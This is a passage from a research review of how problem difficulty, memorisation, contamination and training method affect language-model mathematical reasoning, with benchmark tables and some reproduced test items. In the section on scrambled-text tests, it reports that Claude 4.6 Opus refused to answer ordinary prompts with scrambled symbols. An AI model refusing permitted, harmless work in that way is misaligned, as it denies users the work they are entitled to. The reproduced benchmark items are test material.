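| First-token method | 57.7 | 57.5 | 43.9 |

The new method had the highest average in all three columns, but its lead over random selection in mathematics is well within the reported error of two to three points. Its large lead over m1K with Llama comes entirely from one test, PubMedQA, where m1K scored 32.0% and the new method scored 76.2%. Without that test, the averages are 55.5% for m1K and 55.4% for the new method.

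The difficulty filter also accounts for only a small part of Qwen's medical gain. With every component removed, accuracy was 54.1%. Restoring the filter raised it to 55.0%, about the same as random selection in the main comparison. Most of the remaining gain came from choosing varied solutions and those most sensitive to the disturbance. Both datasets had already been filtered for difficulty, so the filter might matter more on a pool with many easy questions.

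### What a common measure would settle

Much of the disagreement about hard problems in RLVR would probably disappear if every study reported pass rates for the model it trained, based on a hundred attempts per problem. Pikus and colleagues' hardest tenth gave mixed rewards in 30% to 55% of training steps, so the models must have solved many of those problems some of the time. The hard problems in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* had no correct attempts out of eight. Pikus and colleagues' problems produced large gains and these produced almost none, as one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO. A common scale could also show whether the best thirds of Liu and colleagues' two mathematics datasets were about equally hard.

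The studies would also need to report how difficult their test questions are, because the mix of easy and hard questions can change which training set looks better. Suppose one training set raises a model's accuracy by 10 points on easy questions and not at all on hard ones, and another does the reverse. If 80% of the test questions are easy, the first set raises the overall score by 8 points and the second by 2. If 80% are hard, the gains are swapped.

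Even with a better measure of difficulty, researchers would still disagree about whether Pei and colleagues' difficult problems helped because the mathematics was harder or because the solutions were longer. They would also disagree about how much data a developer needs before hard problems become worthwhile.

A pass rate also cannot show whether a model reached its correct answers by sound reasoning or by luck. Even easy problems of similar size can teach different things. In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding task, two sets of such problems taught the model different bad habits.

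## Does fine-tuned skill survive when the problem is altered?

Perturbation tests can help show whether a model has learned a solution template or a general procedure. A template still works when names or numbers change, so the most revealing alterations make the familiar method fail.

### New numbers and a useless clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the altered versions, possibly because the models had seen the original questions in training. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

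Scores also varied from version to version, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce differences this large. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

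A more telling alteration adds an irrelevant clause to the problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Adding worked examples to the prompt that showed how to ignore similar clauses didn't help Llama-3-8B and made Phi-3 slightly worse.

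The kiwi mistake looks like a response to a surface pattern, since in most school problems every number matters and "smaller" often goes with subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that did affect the answer, such as an extra price band for a phone call, and accuracy fell again. That result is harder to interpret because the longer questions need more calculation.

### When the old method fails

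*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests most directly whether models rely on solution templates. Twelve PhD students wrote two versions of each of 279 level-5 problems from MATH: a simple version that the original method still solves, and a hard version that looks almost the same as the original but needs a different method. Both versions have new answers, so a model that recalls the original answer gets no credit.

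In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three picked at random give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three in a row, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people give their presentations in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 20 successful choices and a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that the three must be sitting together, reused the calculation from the original problem and answered 1/12. It failed in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of those failures were of this kind.

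The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Every model did worse on the hard versions, but those also require more advanced mathematics, so even a model that didn't rely on memorised methods would probably lose points. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues examined errors on hard problems when the model could solve an easier version. From 20 such errors, they made a rough estimate that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

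The data are also useful for studying fine-tuning, because 164 of the problems come from MATH's training set, which developers commonly train on, and 115 come from its test set. The next table shows the two groups separately, again in percent.

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple version | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
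| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |

MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems as printed but only 12 of their simple versions, even though the same method works for both. It had apparently memorised particular solutions. The other two models lost much less, and none of the three lost accuracy on the simple versions of test problems. All these problems are from the hardest level of MATH, so models can memorise solutions even to hard problems.

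Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple version. On the hard version, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than five points. They suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would mislead models in the same way, but they didn't train any models to test this.

### Scrambled text

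A problem's format can also change while its mathematics stays the same. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 such changes to the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Some insert "not not" before adjectives or swap words for their opposites and supply a key. Others reverse the order of the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule.

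The strongest models lost little accuracy, with average drops across the 13 changes of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer prompts with scrambled symbols. Open models lost up to 54% on average, and some solved no problems at all after certain changes.

These losses are weak evidence about whether the models rely on templates. All the models handled the changes of wording relatively well, and the open ones struggled mainly when they had to reassemble text from separate letters. That task is difficult because tokens often cover several letters. An answer also counted as wrong if it ran past 32,000 tokens, and reassembling the text uses some of those tokens. Golikov and colleagues found that open models also did worse on an unaltered problem when they had to solve several others first in the same response. Accuracy can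 therefore drop because of the extra work that comes with a problem, even if the model knows how to solve it.

The strongest AI systems now prove open problems in mathematics, so reliance on familiar patterns is not a fixed limit of language models.

### Robust and spurious success

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, use a definition from a competition on predicting which correct answers are fragile. It applies to problems that a model always solves in their original form. Let $a_0$ be the model's accuracy on the original and $a_\phi$ its accuracy on rewrites of type $\phi$, such as rephrasing, typos or distracting details. The largest drop is

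$$\Delta=\max_\phi\,(a_0-a_\phi).$$

The success is robust if $\Delta$ is at most 0.10 and spurious if it is at least 0.25. Cases in between get no label.

A single type of rewrite can therefore decide the label. In the competition's olympiad problems, it was most often an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that there is no solution. In a separate test with 274 samples, one small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never pointed out the contradiction and gave the original answer 44% of the time. That is a weakness, but "spurious" is too strong a word for it, because a model could solve the original problem by sound reasoning and still fail to check whether the premises are consistent.

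The definition also complicates any link between difficulty and robustness. Ishraq and colleagues estimated a problem's difficulty by using the model's internal activity to predict how long a reference model would reason about it. When one robust case and one spurious case were picked at random from the competition problems, the robust one was easier 88% of the time. On MATH problems, the robust one was easier 35% of the time, so the relation was reversed.

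The choice of rewrites may explain the reversal. On MATH, one type of rewrite decided most of the labels, and the organisers had applied it to 88% of level-1 problems but only 45% of level-5 problems, so easy problems had more chances to fail. The competition figure also comes from only 34 labelled cases, so neither direction is well established. Both figures are about the difficulty of the test problems, not the problems a model trained on.

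### Solving a problem before memorising it

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, looked for signs of memorisation during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, a model can often reproduce every worked solution it has seen. For some problems, it learns to reach the right answer with different wording before it memorises the supplied solution, but for others it gives wrong answers until it has memorised that solution.

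Their measure, pre-memorisation train accuracy, captures this difference. After each pass through the data, they sample the model's answers to a training problem and compute the perplexity of the supplied solution. Once the perplexity falls to a threshold $p$ or below, they treat the solution as memorised. If $A_m$ is the accuracy after pass $m$ and $P_m$ is the perplexity, the measure is

$$\min\Big\{\max_{m'\le m} A_{m'}\,\mathbf 1[P_{m'}>p],\; A_m\Big\},$$

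where $\mathbf 1[P_{m'}>p]$ is 1 if the solution was not yet memorised and 0 otherwise. It is roughly the best accuracy the model reached before it memorised the solution. The final $A_m$ lowers the value if the model has since got worse.

Here is an invented example with a threshold of 1.3. Each cell gives accuracy, then perplexity.

| Pass | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 1.9 | 0%, 2.4 |
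| 2 | 70%, 1.5 | 10%, 1.7 |
| 3 | 100%, 1.1 | 100%, 1.2 |

Training accuracy ends at 100% for both problems, but pre-memorisation accuracy is 70% for A and 10% for B.

Averaged over the training set, this measure closely tracked accuracy on the ordinary test set. It accounted for at least 90% of the variation in test accuracy ($R^2\ge0.9$) across runs that differed in learning rate, length and amount of data, according to the published summary. The 2024 version, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, lists values of 0.94, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.88 for two models on GSM8K and MATH, so one is slightly below 0.9. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best prediction, which inflates the fit. However, for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a threshold chosen using one to three runs also worked well on the others.

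The measure also predicted which individual answers were fragile. Kang and colleagues tested models on problems they had been trained on, but forced each answer to begin with "First" or "We know that", which differed from the memorised solution. Accuracy fell substantially from almost perfect, and it fell most on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. This alteration is very mild because the problem stays the same, and a model with a working procedure should be able to continue from either phrase.

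Low pre-memorisation accuracy is a sign of difficulty, because it identifies problems the model couldn't learn to solve in its own way. The result suggests that in SFT, a model is most likely to memorise the problems that are hardest for it.

Problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy can still be good training material. Kang and colleagues used GPT to write rephrased versions of problems where this accuracy was below 75%, repeating the selection over five rounds. To reach the same test accuracy, random selection needed about twice as much data on GSM8K and 1.5 times as much on levels 1 to 3 of MATH. Their method also did better than choosing problems by the number of lines in the solution or by MATH level. Training on several versions of a problem may lead the model to learn the method, since it can't rely on one memorised text. They measured these gains only on the ordinary tests, so it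 is unknown whether the models also did better on altered problems.

### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied memorisation with puzzles whose difficulty they could control. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example:

- Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave."
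- Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight."

The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says that both of them are knights, the answer changes to two knights. A program can alter puzzles this way and check that each new one has exactly one solution.

The researchers measure memorisation by counting the puzzles a model solves, subtracting those it still solves after an alteration, and dividing by the total number of puzzles. A model that solves 90 out of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 90 when they are altered, scores 0.3. A model can also score above zero without having memorised anything. If it had an independent 70% chance of solving each puzzle, altered or not, it would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

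Xie and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini for each puzzle size, from two to eight people, usually on 1,000 training puzzles. Memorisation scores rose during training, but so did accuracy on new puzzles, and the models failed on altered versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved. The memorisation score can rise while this failure rate falls. Suppose a model first solves 20 of 100 training puzzles and can still solve 8 of those after they are altered, then later solves 90 and can still solve 54. Its memorisation score rises from 0.12 to 0.36, while its failure rate drops from 60% to 40%.

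Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes, so the models did learn something general. GPT-4o-mini scored close to zero on eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new ones, compared with the 1 in 256 expected from random guessing.

The fine-tuned models may still have depended on the usual meanings of words. When the researchers changed the puzzles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models' accuracy was nearly zero, even though the puzzles stated the new rule. Changing people's names or the order of the statements reduced accuracy much less. A model can therefore learn a procedure that works on new combinations of statements but fails when a word is given an unusual meaning.

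Memorisation was greater on larger puzzles, and the memorisation score on the training set was around 0.5 for eight-person puzzles. But an altered eight-person puzzle is also harder to solve than an altered three-person one, so this result alone doesn't show that hard training problems encourage memorisation.

Comparing training and test puzzles of the same size partly avoids this problem. When the models had solved a three-person puzzle, they solved its altered version about as often whether the original came from the training set or the test set. With five or eight people, they solved the altered version less often if the original came from the training set. The models had apparently solved more of the large training puzzles by recall.

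Training on hard puzzles could also worsen performance on easy ones. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept repeating assumptions on two-person puzzles without reaching a conclusion.

### When a rising score is recall of the test

A model may also have memorised the test before fine-tuning begins. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this by giving models only the beginning of a problem. One MATH500 problem is to count the whole numbers $n$ above 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. From the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7.

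The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. It had almost certainly seen many of the MATH500 problems in its earlier training. This is a problem for research on difficulty, because many of the experiments use Qwen2.5 models and report scores on MATH500 or AIME 2024.

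Contamination can also produce gains that look like learning. Researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH500 even when RLVR rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, but found that a Llama model gained little or got worse. An unfamiliar chat format in the prompt had lowered Qwen's starting score, and much of its apparent improvement was a return to its score without that format, which involved neither memory nor reasoning.

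For the rest, they point to GRPO's limit on how far training can change a token's probability. With the limit at 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push back at both ends. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pushes back from above. On average, random rewards then make likely tokens even likelier. If the model has memorised an answer, its tokens are already likely, and training can bring out the answer without teaching any mathematics.

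To test this on problems the model couldn't have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. They trained on 700 of each length and tested on 300. Since the answers often have many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually did better than the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined performance.

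This supports the contamination explanation, but the experiment also changed the task from competition mathematics to long arithmetic, and the reward from all-or-nothing to graded. Random rewards might bring out habits that help with competition mathematics, such as laying out a proof well, but not with arithmetic.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model trained with incorrect or random rewards improved slightly even on LiveMathBench, where contamination can't be the cause. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it had probably become better at presenting solutions.

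On MATH500, the researchers saw a pattern more like recall. As training with wrong rewards went on, the Qwen model's perplexity fell on the answers but rose on the full text of problems and answers. Llama's perplexity rose on both. The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, to see where the correct answers came from. They trace the recall to layers 18 to 20 and report that strengthening or weakening particular neurons raises or lowers scores on contaminated tests. However, they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and some of those questions may have improved because of better formatting.

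Contamination doesn't invalidate every comparison between easy and hard training sets, because models that start from the same base have all seen the same test questions. But one training set might draw out memorised answers better than another, for example by teaching a more suitable format. Newer tests help to check for this. In Pei and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of training on difficult problems was about half as large on the three 2025 competitions as on AIME 2024. Much of the advantage therefore remains on tests too recent for the base model to have memorised. Memorisation could explain the drop, but so could differences in the tests' difficulty.

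### The missing comparison

To find out whether hard problems teach more abstract reasoning than easy ones, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on problems of different difficulty, then test every copy on the same problems in both original and altered form. None of the studies covered here does this. Xie and colleagues come closest, training copies on puzzles of different sizes and testing each copy on every size, but they measured the effect of alterations only on puzzles of the size each copy had trained on. Kang and colleagues measured fragility within a training set, and the large comparisons of easy and hard training data used unaltered tests.

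The experiment would be fairly easy to run with existing material. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on easy MATH problems and another on hard ones, with the same teacher and the same number of solution tokens, and then test both on the MATH-Perturb problems that come from MATH's test set. If Yang and colleagues are right that easy problems teach imitation, the copy trained on easy problems should lose more accuracy on the hard versions than the other copy.

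The result would depend on how the researcher measures the loss. Suppose altering the problems lowers the easy-trained copy's accuracy from 40% to 20% and the hard-trained copy's from 60% to 36%. The hard-trained copy loses more points (24 against 20) but keeps a larger share of its original accuracy (60% against 50%). Some answers would also change from right to wrong because of random variation between attempts, so the researcher should ask the original questions twice and subtract the losses that occur without any alteration.

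## Do the kind of problem and the training method matter more?

The four views differ on how hard training problems should be, but all of them imply that difficulty is important. It may matter less than they imply. Two equally hard sets of problems can differ in how varied they are, which methods work on them and how much explanation their solutions include. A developer can also train a model on the same problems in different ways. Several studies have changed one of these factors, and some of the effects are large.

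### Variety

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, asked whether choosing difficult examples for SFT works better than choosing at random. They measured difficulty in five ways:

- perplexity;
- confidence, the average probability the model gave the correct answer over several passes through the data;
- variability, how much that probability changed from pass to pass;
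- variance of gradients, how much the model's sensitivity to the words of the question changed during training;
- usable information, how much seeing the question helped the model predict the answer.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. For each measure of difficulty, they kept only the hardest examples, from 1% to 75% of the total. Random selection was always competitive and often the best method.

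Pandia and colleagues suspect that the hardest examples are too similar to each other. They measured coverage, meaning how well a selected subset represents the variety of the full data.

1. They run every example through the model before fine-tuning and record its internal activity at the last token.
2. They group examples with similar activity into clusters.
3. They calculate the share of the full data in each cluster ($P$) and the share of the subset in each cluster ($Q$).
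4. They compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Suppose the full data splits evenly between two clusters. A subset with the same split has a divergence of 0, one with an 80–20 split has 0.05, and one drawn from only one cluster has 0.22.

Models tended to be more accurate when divergence was lower, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 for the six combinations of model and dataset. These figures probably overstate the effect of coverage, because each one combines subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data will resemble the full data more than one with 1% does, and it also gives the model more to learn from. Correlations at a fixed size would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size. Pandia and colleagues say that they haven't established causation.

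They also selected for coverage directly, by dividing the data into 500 clusters and drawing one example from each. On the three sets of questions, this did about as well as random selection and usually better than selection by difficulty score. Combining coverage with difficulty, by choosing the example with the highest perplexity in each cluster, did not improve the results further.

The researchers then used 50,000 examples from the much broader Tülu 3 training mixture. Averaged over five subset sizes, selecting for coverage beat random selection by 0.4 to 0.9 points on each of three tests. Selecting by difficulty did worst with very small subsets. With 500 examples, selecting by perplexity gave 11.5% on the reasoning tasks in BBH, compared with 47.4% for random selection. With 2,500 examples, results for every difficulty score were within two points of random selection on BBH. But on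 a programming test, they were all still at least five points lower than random selection with 12,500 examples.

These results are hard to apply to mathematics. In the three main tasks, the model only has to name an option, so the training can't teach it to work through a long problem. The evidence from mathematics is mixed. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues got better results from random questions than from questions spread evenly over subject areas. A random subset also contains both easy and hard examples, so this result partly supports mixing levels of difficulty.

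### Problems with more than one answer

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, changed the structure of the individual problems. The model sees an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, and compares the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct.

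A model can derive these answers by writing $|a-b|=2$, choosing one digit and calculating the other. It can also enumerate candidates, checking 00, 01, 02 and so on. Guessing works quite well here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct. But each extra digit multiplies the number of candidates by ten, while adding only a little work to a derivation.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions that all allow several inputs for the same output. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs for each. On six new functions of the same kind, it reached about 91% accuracy. Another language model classified its solutions and counted 85% as derivations. (On a sample of 100 solutions, these labels matched human ones 96% of the time.)

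The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways. In one test, the model had to find three to six inputs, and its accuracy stayed above 80%. The share of derivations fell below 50% on the other three tests, which used longer outputs, longer outputs with more answers, and functions whose output has a different length from the input. Accuracy on the functions that change the length was 6%. In most of the failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of tokens.

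The model had learned a general method and used it on familiar problems, but often abandoned it on problems where guessing was least likely to work. Reading its solutions to ordinary test problems wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

Pang and Wang trained a second copy on an equal mix of these problems and problems with exactly one answer. One of the added functions reverses the input and adds 1 to every digit, so the output 22 can come only from 11. This copy was no more accurate on the familiar type of problem. On the functions that change the length, however, derivations made up 93% of its solutions, compared with 48% for the first copy, and its accuracy was 22% instead of 5%. (These are averages over three runs.)

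Greater difficulty doesn't readily explain the improvement. Reversing a one-answer function takes one simple calculation per digit, while reversing a function with several possible inputs can require exploring many branches. The second copy's rewards lagged early in training but then caught up. Variety doesn't explain the improvement either, since adding 18 more functions of the original kind didn't help. The improvement also appeared with a different set of functions.

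The added problems mostly changed which method the model used. The second copy derived its answers 93% of the time on the hardest test, but most of those answers were still wrong. Training on a mix with three one-answer problems for every original problem led to even more derivations but lower accuracy, because the model made more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes gave too few answers.

The first copy may have been choosing its method by a surface pattern. A simple classifier could predict the method better than chance from the model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. For the second copy, a classifier could do this only after the model had gone through the function's code.

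The benefit for ordinary mathematics is uncertain. The second copy averaged 39.8% on six mathematics tests, compared with 35.9% for the first, but seven questions on the three smallest tests account for most of that gap. The main experiments also used only one base model. Two others were unsuitable for the comparison because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27% on the familiar problems, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct nearly mastered them within 20 training steps.

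### Information gained per step

Pang and Wang explain their result by how much information each step provides. If there are $|\mathcal Y|$ possible answers and $|\mathcal Y^*|$ of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

$$D=\log_2\frac{|\mathcal Y|}{|\mathcal Y^*|}$$

bits of information. For the function based on differences, with output 22, this is $\log_2(100/16)$, or 2.6 bits. Writing $|a-b|=2$ provides all of it at once, while ruling out a single wrong guess provides about 0.01 bits. The function that reverses the input requires 6.6 bits, because only one string in 100 is correct. Guessing is therefore much less likely to succeed, but derivation is as easy as before.

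The checker sees only the final answer, but its rewards can still favour informative steps. Let $p(s_t)$ be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from the point it has reached after $t$ tokens. The advantage of the next token is then

$$\Delta p_t=p(s_{t+1})-p(s_t).$$

If writing the equation raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%, that step has an advantage of 0.6. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but Pang and Wang prove that with large groups, its average update points in the same direction as one based on $\Delta p_t$, the change in the chance of success at each step. On this account, one-answer problems encourage derivation because they widen the gap in reward between deriving and guessing.

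The theory predicts that other obstacles to guessing should also increase derivation. Pang and Wang tested this by lowering the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and, separately, by forbidding certain digits in the answer. Both changes made the problems harder and increased the share of derivations, though neither produced the best accuracy overall. Greater difficulty can therefore have the same effect as one-answer problems if it hinders guessing more than derivation.

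The formula for $\Delta p_t$ holds for any task that gives a reward only at the end, so it doesn't predict which method a model will use on unfamiliar functions. It also describes an average over many attempts, and Ran-Milo and colleagues showed with their two chains that this average can favour the right method by too little for training to make visible progress.

### Longer problems and new combinations

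Pang and Wang's hardest tests still require a method the model had practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine methods or find a new one. They wrote 40 problem generators in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic to test three kinds of generalisation.

- **Exploratory:** the same skill on a more complex problem. A model that has trained on counting rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a 12-sided figure.
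- **Compositional:** two skills that the model practised separately. After finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative:** a problem that looks familiar but needs a different method. In training, the model can solve cubic equations by testing a short list of fractions. The test includes $x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$, which has no such solution. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns it into $t^5-32/t^5=4$, a quadratic equation in $t^5$, and gives $x=2^{3/5}-2^{2/5}$.

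Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. The table gives some of the results.

| Kind of test | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (logic puzzles) | 30% before training, 91% after | 83% after training |
| Exploratory (geometry) | up 31 points | up 8 points |
| Compositional | one skill rose from 13% to 69% | usually up less than 6 points |
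| Transformative (matrix rank) | up 56 points | down 30 points, from 70% |

The matrix result is the most informative about templates because the base model could already solve most of the test problems, and training on the familiar method made it worse at them. On the other transformative tests, the base model usually scored below 20% and training rarely helped. Those scores are harder to interpret because a model can fail by lacking the necessary mathematics or by continuing to use an old method. The "hard" versions in MATH-Perturb have the same limitation.

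The researchers also extended the training problems from difficulty levels 1 and 2 to levels 1 to 4, but accuracy on level-5 common-divisor problems stayed at 3%. But these levels depend on the size of the answer, so the model may have learned the procedure and made mistakes with large numbers.

Using one rule many times is a simpler form of combination. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated word problems in which each step uses the result of the one before. For example, Ben has three more apples than Anna, Cara has two more than Ben, and so on. They trained models with GRPO on problems of one to five steps and tested them on problems of up to 18 steps.

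| Model and training | 10 steps | 11 or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, before training | 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, random order | 60% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, easy to hard | 63% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 62% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random order | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, easy to hard | 94% | 87% |

The models learned to continue the procedure well beyond the trained length, but mastering short problems first gave them no consistent advantage. Mordig and colleagues also found no consistent advantage with the other models, tasks and orders they tried. All the orders used problems from the same range of difficulty, so the result doesn't contradict Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that a training set needs some easier problems.

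GRPO therefore seems better at extending a procedure than at joining two different ones. Sun, Hu and colleagues did find gains of 7.5 to 15 points for some pairs of closely related skills, but the gains shrank sharply or disappeared when they replaced one or both of those skills in training with others. The choice of training problems may matter more than their difficulty for teaching a model to combine skills.

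### Teaching the abstraction directly

A developer could also state the general rule in the training text instead of hoping that the model infers it from examples. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) did this with grade-school mathematics in *AbstRaL*.

1. A language model replaces the numbers in a problem with symbols. If Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, the ages become "in0" and "in1".
2. The model in training breaks the question into smaller ones, restates the conditions it needs for each, and writes a formula such as out0 = in0 + in1.
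3. A program extracts the formulas, puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

The training consists of SFT on GSM8K solutions in this form, followed by GRPO. One part of the reward depends on the final answer. The other compares the model's formula with a reference formula:

$$r_{\max}\left(1-\frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer formula}}\right).$$

If the model writes a minus sign instead of the plus sign above, it gets one of the formula's five symbols wrong and receives 80% of the credit for this part.

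GSM-Plus is a collection of altered GSM8K problems. The table shows percentage scores on the original problems and on versions with an irrelevant condition added.

| Model and test | Eight worked examples in the prompt | Ordinary reinforcement learning | AbstRaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, original | 42.4 | 38.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, irrelevant condition | 22.7 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
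| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, original | 91.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, irrelevant condition | 76.3 | 81.5 | 82.3 |

The method helped the small model a great deal. The larger model scored less than a point higher with it than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the altered problems, and four points lower on the originals. Its accuracy therefore dropped less partly because it started lower.

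AbstRaL almost eliminated the drop in scores from changing the numbers, which is unsurprising because the model works with symbols and doesn't do the arithmetic. Its resistance to irrelevant conditions depends more on step 2. When Gao and colleagues kept the symbols but removed the smaller questions and the restated conditions, the larger model's score on problems with irrelevant conditions fell from 82.3% to 66.8%. The method also needed reinforcement learning. Without it, the small model scored 29.6% on versions of GSM-Symbolic with new names and numbers, below both the 44.6% it scored with the full method and the 34.0% it scored with examples in the prompt.

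All the training problems came from GSM8K, so these gains didn't require harder ones. The small model's score on MATH, a harder test, also rose from 30.0% to 34.7% after this training. The larger model's score changed by only 0.4 points.

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught models theorems without the problems they came from. Their method, Theorem-SFT, trains models on entries that give a theorem's conditions, what each part refers to, and how to apply it. An entry for Pythagoras's theorem would list a right angle as a condition, identify the hypotenuse as the side opposite it, and give a triangle without a right angle as a counterexample. Other entries show how to combine two to five theorems. The researchers wanted to prevent mistakes such as applying Pythagoras's theorem because the words "right angle" appear, even when the angle isn't 90 degrees.

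Theorem-SFT used about 6,400 rules extracted from MATH's training set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 30.6% on MATH500 before training, 23.4% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that training set, and 39.4% after Theorem-SFT. On GSM1K, a test of basic arithmetic problems, Theorem-SFT raised the score by only about one point.

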